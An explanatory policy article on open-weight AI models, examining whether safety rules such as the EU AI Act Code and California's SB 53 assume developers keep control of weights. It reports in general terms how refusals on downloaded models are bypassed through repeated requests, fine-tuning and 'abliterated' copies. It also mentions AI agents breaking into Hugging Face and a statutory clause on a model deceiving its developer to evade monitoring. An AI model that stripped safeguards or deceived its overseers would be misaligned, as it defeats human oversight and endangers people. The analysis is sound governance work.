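# Closed-deployment assumptions in AI safety rules and the burden on open-weight release

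## Open weights, hosted access and the rules at issue

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developers of most of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, instead keep the weights on their own computers, and people reach the models through an app or an API, a programming interface that other software can call. Since about 2023, companies and governments have written safety rules for the most capable models. Some of those rules concern what a developer does after release to watch for misuse, repair a safeguard that fails or take a faulty model out of service. A company that hosts its own model can do these things, but one that has published the weights may not be able to, and people in AI policy disagree about what the law should require of it instead.

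### What a download contains

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a likely continuation. The stored numbers that govern the arithmetic are called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly each time its predictions are wrong. Training accounts for most of the expense, and the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can therefore repurpose the model without paying to train it again. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the part of openness that matters most for governance.

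A model's weights can take up a lot of storage. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), the download is about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model requires a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors. Hardly anyone can run it at home, but a company, a university or a criminal group can run it on a rented server. Smaller open-weight models fit on a personal device.

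Someone with the file can run the model without sending any data back to the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change its behavior, and then copy and share the result. No provider can alter or retire the model they build on, a benefit listed in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Defenders gain from this as well as attackers. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

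### One harmful request, followed through both arrangements

Suppose a man asks a model to write working attack code for a flaw in software a hospital runs.

Under hosted access, every request passes through the developer's servers, which gives the developer several chances to stop misuse, some of them after the first failure. Someone seeking dangerous content first needs an account, which usually gives the developer an email address and a payment card. A classifier (a smaller model trained to spot dangerous content) can block the request before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the main model's training may lead it to decline. If the model complies anyway, another classifier can hold back the answer. If the answer gets out, the developer may still have a log. Its staff can find the exchange the next day, close the account, search for others with the same pattern and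 retrain the classifier on the wording that worked. If the model proves far too good at this kind of task, the developer can switch it off for everybody. People do get around hosted models' refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking, and a banned user can open a new account.

Suppose instead that he has downloaded the weights and types the same request into a server he controls. The download may be the last thing anyone else could observe. He has no account, the developer receives no logs, and he has no reason to install the classifiers, which are separate programs. Only the refusal training inside the weights remains. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally declined cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. If repetition fails, he can fine-tune the refusals away or download a copy from which someone else has removed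 them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions. Even if the police tell the developer about him, it has no account to close, and publishing a safer version would not change his copy.

The two cases differ in continuing control, which is the developer's ability, after release, to see how people use a model and to change it, restrict it or switch it off. AISI says that monitoring, classifiers and bans "cannot be universally applied" once the weights are public. They can still be applied in some cases, because many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. Such a host could screen the hospital request much as a developer would, but the man making the request can choose his host or run the model without one.

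Hosted access also does not mean that a developer uses the control it has. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as a hosted service in July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between the launch and that date, AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to publish the weights. Demand had overwhelmed its computers within three days, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes publication as a way to spread the model over other companies' machines.

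### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source". People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that in AI the term mainly refers to open weights. In software, open source means anyone may read, change and redistribute the code, under a licence that allows any use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended it to AI, where it covers the code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

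Open-weight models also often have licences too restrictive to count as open-source in the strict sense. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026 under terms that let people run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, including commercially, but subject to an acceptable use policy. Very large operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

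None of this affects the man with the hospital request, who can retrain the model whether or not the training data came with it. It matters to lawyers because legislators have written exemptions from AI rules in terms of open source.

### Who does what after release

Once a model's weights are released, the developer is one of several parties involved with it. For example, Amazon trained Ergo, Hugging Face distributes the files, and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock runs the model for paying customers. Everyone who hosts, modifies, builds on or uses a model after its release is a downstream actor.

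| Actor | Role | What it can see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Use of its own hosted service, if it runs one |
| Hub | Stores the files and lets people download them | Downloads from its site; it can delete a listing but not the copies people already have |
| Cloud host | Runs the model and sells access | Accounts and requests on its own machines, unless it has promised not to look |
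| Modifier | Fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model, and often republishes it | Its own changes |
| Deployer | Builds the model into a product | Its own customers' use |
| User | Makes the request | Everything, when running the model on their own hardware |

One company can fill several of these roles, as Amazon does. Business Standard reported that Amazon offers Ergo on Bedrock without retaining prompts or outputs and without giving its operators access. These terms appeal to customers with confidential data, such as banks, but they also mean that the party best placed to notice misuse has agreed to keep no record of it.

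### Safety frameworks and how they entered the law

The rules at issue grew out of documents that companies wrote for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's written account of which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what precautions it will take when a model has them. Under a typical commitment, the company will not deploy a model without safeguards of a stated strength if tests show that the model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. They included Meta, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, all of which release open weights.

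In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no capability testing, and that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment against its own framework.

Lawmakers then made the promise a duty for the largest developers. Companies may sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to writing a framework and following it. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

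The European duties that most burden open release apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

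Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, and a model below the presumption threshold can be far more capable than one above it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training the original GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the threshold. It estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), a little over half the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. The compute figures are outside estimates of training runs that the companies have not fully described, but the 22-point gap in capability scores is large.

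### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), though American releases such as Ergo have begun to compete. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, and estimates of the gap vary considerably depending on who measures it.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models in general capability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. If its central score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also notes that its figure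 may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

Newer figures for general capability show no clear trend. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By 3 December it had grown to 93, because no open model had done better in the month since. The figure for Ergo was 177. His figures for earlier launches also vary: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

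Open models do worse on other measures. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores and an estimate that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as chip controls tighten and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs.

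Officials have scrutinized cyber capability most closely. In July 2026 AISI reported that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (or Zhipu), did about as well as closed models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks on a network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the sharp jump that two closed models made in April.

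Tests of Kimi K3 gave an early and partial answer. It beat GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, 32 per cent to 24, but never ran code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On a 32-step network attack it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders, though UK AISI / CAISI saw it complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened.

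Most of these readings fall between three and eight months. If that holds, the capabilities that leading companies now offer only behind accounts, filters and logs will be available to download without those controls in well under a year. AISI describes the interval as preparation time for defenders.

Open-source advocates argue, as they did in the July 2026 dispute over open weights, that AI safety rules rest on a closed-deployment assumption, stated or not, that the developer keeps control of the model. If they are right, the rules favour companies that never publish their weights, whatever the merits of the particular model. Whether they are right depends on what each duty requires and whether a developer who has published the weights can still do it. For duties such a developer cannot meet, the remaining questions are whether testing before release, safeguards built into the weights or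 licence terms can serve the same purpose, and whether the most capable models should have an open-source exemption at all.

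## The charge that safety rules assume closed deployment

In September 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, submitted comments on draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for managing the misuse of powerful models. Mozilla (2024) said the recommended practices "imply that the AI model is centrally controlled and deployed". It said open-source projects do not work that way, so the guidance was inapplicable to them, unhelpful or at worst harmful.

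People who make this charge rarely set out the whole argument. In full it runs:

1. Some safety duties require continuing control of the model.
2. Publishing the weights ends that control.
3. A duty that a developer cannot meet works as a ban.
4. A ban on open release benefits companies that sell hosted access.
5. Lawmakers should therefore rewrite the duties or exempt open release from them.

### The loss of control is common ground

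Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the first in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. They now say that many protocols in Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab's earlier general safety framework, which some of them helped write, assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relies on identity checks for users, filters on an API's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model.

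NIST had noticed the problem too. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its first draft as warning that sharing a model's weights can "significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it.

On the second step, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to roll back every copy of a published model or to guarantee that users adopt a fix. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise holds that a developer loses all the control a host would have over a copy once someone downloads it.

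None of this by itself favours open release. *MAIAM* starts from the same two steps and concludes that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models, though it would leave less capable ones open.

### Whether an impossible duty is a ban

A duty can work as a ban only if it is binding, and NIST's guidelines were voluntary, so a developer could fall short of them without breaking the law. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), still had "monitor and respond to misuse" among its seven objectives, but it let organisations pursue them in whatever way they considered appropriate and proportionate. It also added a section on what cloud companies, hosting platforms and other downstream actors could do. Mozilla still had reason to object early, since lawmakers have already turned the companies' own voluntary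 frameworks into statutory duties.

The burden on open developers also depends on how a rule is worded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls duties over downstream use "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for them. About particular proposals on liability and watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI output), it says only that open developers would struggle to comply if the rules applied strictly no matter how other people had adapted the model. A developer could meet a duty to take reasonable steps, however, by doing what remains possible.

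Even if the duty is both binding and strict, an obvious reply is that the developer could have complied until the day it published the model. In the hospital example, the developer has no account to close because it chose a kind of release without accounts, when it could have offered the same model from its own servers. Similarly, a rule that cars must have brakes does not ban cars, and a manufacturer that left them out would have a weak excuse if it said its cars could not stop.

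*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to liability law. It lists refraining from high-risk activity and "maintaining their ability to limit harms that occur post-release" among the ways developers might show due care. On that view, giving up control of a model is no defence and may itself be a failure of due care.

Advocates of open release answer that people want these models partly because the developer has given up control. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, stresses that open-source permission lasts, so the original developer cannot later withdraw it from people who have built on its work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), describes professional users who need to keep classified or legally privileged material on their own machines, and authorised security testers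 whose work commercial providers regularly refuse to help with. A developer cannot log these people's requests and also promise that nobody else will see them. The comparison with brakes fails here because, unlike adding brakes to a car, letting a developer monitor a model and switch it off remotely changes what it is, and it is no longer open-weight in any useful sense.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that open developers have been careless, but it doesn't show that the exchange is always worth making. Privacy and independence easily justify the loss of control when a model can do little damage. They are a much weaker justification if the model could give real help to someone making a pathogen, and in that case the retort regains most of its force.

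The retort also assumes that developers who host their models use the control they keep. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem when its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Mishcon de Reya.

### Responsibility follows control

Another answer to the retort is that somebody must be responsible for preventing misuse, but it should be whoever is in a position to do it. Slater argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and that lawmakers should not broadly require developers to police downstream use.

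His main example comes from outside AI. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. That suits iOS or Windows, but many versions of Linux have no central accounts, and volunteers maintain some of them. After open-source groups complained, legislators revised the text to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

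Slater says the lesson is not that open projects should be exempt from regulation, but the Californian remedy is, in form, an exemption for open licences. It works tolerably well because companies with user accounts must still ask for ages, and a legislature can accept some teenagers installing Linux. Such an exemption would work less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the few people who got around the rule would be the ones it was meant to stop.

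In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, discusses in more detail who controls what. He would hold developers responsible for training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. Repositories would check files and give accurate information about where a model came from. Companies that build products would decide which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety in the United States, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test and a bar can lose its licence.

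Drupal shows how the division works. The project isn't responsible for a fraudster's website merely because the fraudster used its code. But when someone reports a security flaw, its volunteers and staff can prepare a fix, publish an advisory and tell site owners to upgrade, all without controlling anyone else's copy. Slater's inclusion of knowledge alongside control therefore matters, because a developer that learns of a dangerous fault can warn people even when it cannot repair their copies.

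Under the principle, the developer is still responsible for the release itself, because the developer controls publication. Buytaert accepts this, and writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block publication if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one eventually would.

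His second condition is very demanding. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or European government would often struggle to show that stopping one domestic release would keep a similar model off the internet.

Any scheme that assigns responsibility to whoever has control also has a gap, because that person may be impossible to find. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) considers a terrorist who causes a pandemic with the help of an altered open-weight model. Even under the version of the EU's AI Act then being negotiated, with no open-source exemption, the paper expected liability to fall on the unknown person who had altered and republished the model. It concluded that this no longer seemed reasonable once large models had proved easy to alter. Three years later, Tse and colleagues still treat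 the question of who is responsible for harmful modifications as unsettled. Regulators could partly address the problem by looking for intermediaries they can find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests using distribution channels to track the effects of open models, because their developers may be poorly placed to do so.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

By July 2026, Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in their defence, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Mozilla. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google, missing at first, signed over the weekend.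 Microsoft's longer version of the letter lists both, along with Amazon.

The letter asks policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks them not to confuse distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful cases through targeted law.

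On safety, the letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. It names no specific duty to monitor, report or withdraw. It comes closest to the charge about closed deployment when it says that openness allows protections based on demonstrated harm "rather than assuming that closed systems are safer by default".

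Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed with using targeted law against improper distillation.

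Amodei rejected two claims that he attributed to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter is more cautious in places, saying only that openness "may be" an important path to safety. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

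Amodei gave three reasons why open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones: it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. All three follow from the loss of continuing control that the letter also concedes. Amodei asked for controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not demand that open developers monitor or recall their models. Open developers can test a model before publishing it, so his proposals do not depend on a power they lack.

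OpenAI, Google and Microsoft may have signed because of other interests, even if restrictions on open release benefit companies that sell hosted access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent out the computers on which customers run open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that OpenAI may have worried more about the government deciding which models companies can offer. A few weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market.

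The signatures are therefore weak evidence of who would gain from a ban. Amodei's statement is better evidence, because he wrote that the proposed ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", though he denied that this had ever been his aim. The gain could still be smaller than it looks. That ban concerned Chinese models, so American open-weight developers might have gained some of the customers, and users who cannot send their data to an outside company might not have bought hosted access. Axios adds that restrictions could raise the cost of AI and limit its adoption, which might also reduce the closed companies' margins.

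### Impossible, costly or designed to exclude

Critics often argue together that an open developer cannot meet a duty, that meeting it costs too much, and that it was meant to keep open models out. These complaints need different evidence and call for different remedies.

Watermarking is an example of the first. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) noted that the watermarks then available for language models did not survive modification of the model. If a law had required developers to guarantee that every output carried a mark, whoever produced it, an open developer could not have complied by spending more money. Lawmakers would have had to change the duty or assign it to someone else.

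The cost of compliance is a separate problem, and Mozilla listed it as one, saying that NIST's practices put a disproportionate burden on everyone outside a handful of very large companies. That group includes small companies with closed models, but it doesn't obviously include Meta or Amazon when they publish weights. Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about Anthropic's testing proposal, whose cost a rich laboratory could absorb more easily than a small open-source team. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting less capable models, as Amodei proposed, or by scaling requirements to the developer's size.

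Liability for downstream harm falls between the two. An open developer can comply by paying damages, but Bommasani and colleagues warned that the liability could be severe, since anyone can modify the model to produce illegal content. They called this an asymmetric compliance burden, in which a rule that applies to all developers alike weighs more heavily on open ones.

The accusation of deliberate exclusion is about motive. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's position suits its business, as Nvidia's does, since every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. That doesn't make either company's arguments false.

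Where the drafting history is visible, the assumption of closed deployment looks more like neglect than an attempt to shut open projects out. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, complained that NIST's first draft treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought". The second draft covered other actors in the supply chain more fully, and California's legislators changed their age-check rule after open-source groups objected. People trying to exclude open projects would have had little reason to make those changes. Some companies that lobby for safety rules may still have that aim, but the accusation needs evidence about the particular rule and the people who pressed for it.

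### Rewriting a duty can make it stricter

If an open developer cannot meet a duty, lawmakers can give the duty to someone who can, replace it with a release-time measure (a precaution completed before or at publication), or exempt open models. They can also keep the duty and accept that it prevents some releases, as *MAIAM* would for the most capable models. The five-step argument does not show which option is right, because none of its steps compares the benefits of a particular release with the harm.

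Critics object to exemptions for open-source AI on grounds of fairness as well as danger. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as proprietary systems, with only a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

A rewritten duty does not have to be lighter, either. Tse and colleagues replace the measures in their general framework that need continuing control with ones that don't. They want open-weight developers to apply a lower threshold for dangerous capability, because filters and account bans won't be available to catch misuse after release. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after fine-tuning, not by how it behaves on the day of release. A model that a company could safely offer through an API might therefore be too dangerous to release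 as open weights. Z.AI, whose reputation rests on open weights, endorsed that conclusion.

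## Which safety duties require control of the weights

People who say that AI safety rules assume closed deployment start from the premise that some duties require continuing control of a model. The wording of the rules shows how many do. Each duty falls into one of three classes, depending on what a developer can still do once other people have copies of the weights:

- Class A: the developer can complete the duty before release, or repeat it later using only its own copy of the model and its own records.
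- Class B: the developer can still perform the duty after release, but less well than a company that hosts its model.
- Class C: the developer cannot perform the duty without continuing control.

In the case of the man who wants attack code for a hospital's software, testing beforehand whether the model can write it is a class A duty. Finding out that he used the model in an attack is class B, because the developer may hear of the attack from the police or the press but will never see his requests. Blocking a request he sends to the model on his own server is class C.

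The classes concern copies of a model on other people's machines. A developer that also sells hosted access, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, has the same powers over its own service as any company that keeps its weights closed.

### The texts and whom they cover

The binding rule in Europe is Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which contains ten commitments. Keeping them does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

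The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report with it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and follow a safety framework. In 2026 the New York State Legislature replaced the first version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with a text that repeats many of SB 53's clauses almost word for word.

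Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two statutes. The duties in LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, are mostly familiar and include a framework, transparency reports and incident reports. The main addition, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is an annual independent audit from 2028. The promises sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 predate all these texts and have no legal force.

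Some capable open-weight models trigger none of the statutory duties below. Epoch's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one, so its developer owes none of these duties for that model unless the Commission designates it.

### The duties in three classes

| Duty | Source | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing | European Union, Article 55(1)(a) | A | The developer can test its own copy at any time |
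| "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | European Union, Article 55(1)(b) | B | Assessment needs no control, but later fixes reach only new downloads and the developer's own service |
| "Keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents | European Union, Article 55(1)(c); European Commission's Code, Commitment 9 | B | The developer can report only what it hears about |
| Maintain adequate cybersecurity | European Union, Article 55(1)(d); European Commission's Code, Commitment 6 | A | Under the Code, the duty lapses for a model once its weights are public |
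| Write, follow and update a safety framework | European Commission's Code, Commitment 1; California Legislature; New York State Legislature; LegiScan on SB 315; in part, the Seoul promises | A | A framework governs the developer's own conduct |
| Analyse risks and report on them "before placing a model on the market" | European Commission's Code, Commitments 2, 3 and 7 | A | The developer works on its own copy |
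| Update that report if its justification "has been materially undermined" | European Commission's Code, Measure 7.6 | B | The reason for an update may lie in uses the developer cannot see |
| "Conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" | European Commission's Code, Measure 3.5 | B | The developer can look for public signs of misuse but sees no requests |
| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | European Commission's Code, Measure 4.2 | A | The decision comes before publication |
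| If they are not, "restrict" or "withdraw" the model | European Commission's Code, Measure 4.2 | B | The developer can stop offering the model, but existing copies remain |
| If they are not, "recall the model" | European Commission's Code, Measure 4.2 | C | Nobody can retrieve or disable every copy |
| Apply safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle" | European Commission's Code, Commitment 5 | B | Users can remove trained refusals and need not install separate filters |
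| Assign responsibility for risks and keep records | European Commission's Code, Commitments 8 and 10 | A | This is internal organisation |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | California Legislature; New York State Legislature; LegiScan on SB 315 | A | The developer finishes it by release day |
| Describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" | California Legislature; New York State Legislature | A | Published weights are outside the clause |
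| Report critical safety incidents | California Legislature; New York State Legislature; LegiScan on SB 315 | B | The developer can report only what it hears about |
| Summarise the risks of using its models internally | California Legislature; New York State Legislature; LegiScan on SB 315 | A | The model is running on the developer's own machines |
| File a disclosure statement | New York State Legislature; LegiScan on SB 315 | A | This is paperwork about the company |
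| Undergo an annual independent audit | Skadden on SB 315 | A | The auditor examines the developer's own compliance |

Eleven of the nineteen rows are in class A, seven in class B and one in class C. Dividing the texts more finely would change these proportions, and the counts do not reflect how much each duty matters. Still, very little of what these texts require is completely impossible for a developer that has published its weights.

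### Guarding weights that anyone can download

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list adequate cybersecurity protection among the duties for models with systemic risk. This duty seems at first impossible to meet for open-weight models, because a developer cannot protect weights from theft after releasing them to the public.

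The European Commission's Code requires signatories to keep up their security measures for a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". California and New York get a similar result by asking developers how they secure "unreleased" weights.

The commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because thieves would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one they could download. When Moonshot publishes a strong open-weight model, closed competitors may therefore no longer have this security duty for their weaker models. The commitment does not specify how to treat a model that is weaker in general but better in a particular area, such as virology.

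A developer that publishes one version of a model still seems to have a duty to guard any unpublished version that is more capable than anything available for download, because the Code's glossary distinguishes versions with different tuning or safeguards.

The duty to secure the weights applies in full until they are published. The developer must keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights and check the backgrounds of staff who could access them. These precautions matter even if the developer plans to publish the weights, because testing may show that the model is too dangerous to release, and the developer could no longer withhold it if the weights had leaked during testing.

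Publishing the weights can help a developer comply with the Code. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and the Code accepts public download as one way to do this. Signatories must also offer evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not have published.

### Allowances for what a developer cannot know

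The class B duties matter more because a strict reading could make some of them impossible to meet, though much of the wording prevents this. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories report the facts of an incident "to the best of their knowledge". If they lack information, such as the inputs that produced a harmful output, they record that it is missing. They describe how other companies have built the model into products only as far as they know. Under the American statutes, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident.

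The Code's monitoring measure lists eleven example methods. Nine of them, including bug bounties, incident forms and searches of public forums and known malware, can be done without seeing individual requests. The Code requires monitoring inside AI products only when a signatory provides or deploys those products itself. Another example, monitoring a model's hidden chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), is expressly for models whose weights are not public.

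The word "appropriate", which qualifies many of the measures, protects open developers less than it seems to. The Code defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". A company that did very little monitoring would probably not meet that definition by arguing that it could do no better after publishing the weights. It would have to show that its monitoring could reveal whether the risk was still acceptable.

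### Clauses that do assume a host

A few definitions do assume closed deployment, but they mostly lighten the burden on open developers. In the European Commission's Code, post-market monitoring lasts until the developer retires the model "from being made available on the market". Retiring a hosted model ends its use, but people can keep using an open-weight model for years after its developer deletes the listing. The developer could argue that its monitoring duty ended with the deletion, though the argument would be weaker if hubs and cloud companies were still offering the model.

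SB 53 has similar gaps. Under the law, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around "the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A copy on someone else's server has no such controls to get around. The law also counts "unauthorized" modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. A permissive licence authorises users to remove a model's refusals, so this clause may not cover deaths that result. Those deaths could still count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the risk was of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or doing more than a billion dollars' damage.

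A person who removes a model's refusals also appears to have no duties under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier can become the provider of a systemic-risk model, so the gap may be smaller in Europe.

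These gaps are a problem for safety, and lawmakers may want to close them. But they are poor evidence that the assumption of closed deployment puts a heavier burden on open release.

### The duty to keep risk acceptable

Signatories of the European Commission's Code may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the duty most likely to stop an open release, though it doesn't mention control of the weights. The company first defines tiers of risk, based mainly on capability, and explains how it will use them to decide what is acceptable. It then tests the model and adds a safety margin, which must allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the risk is too high, the company must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or not release it.

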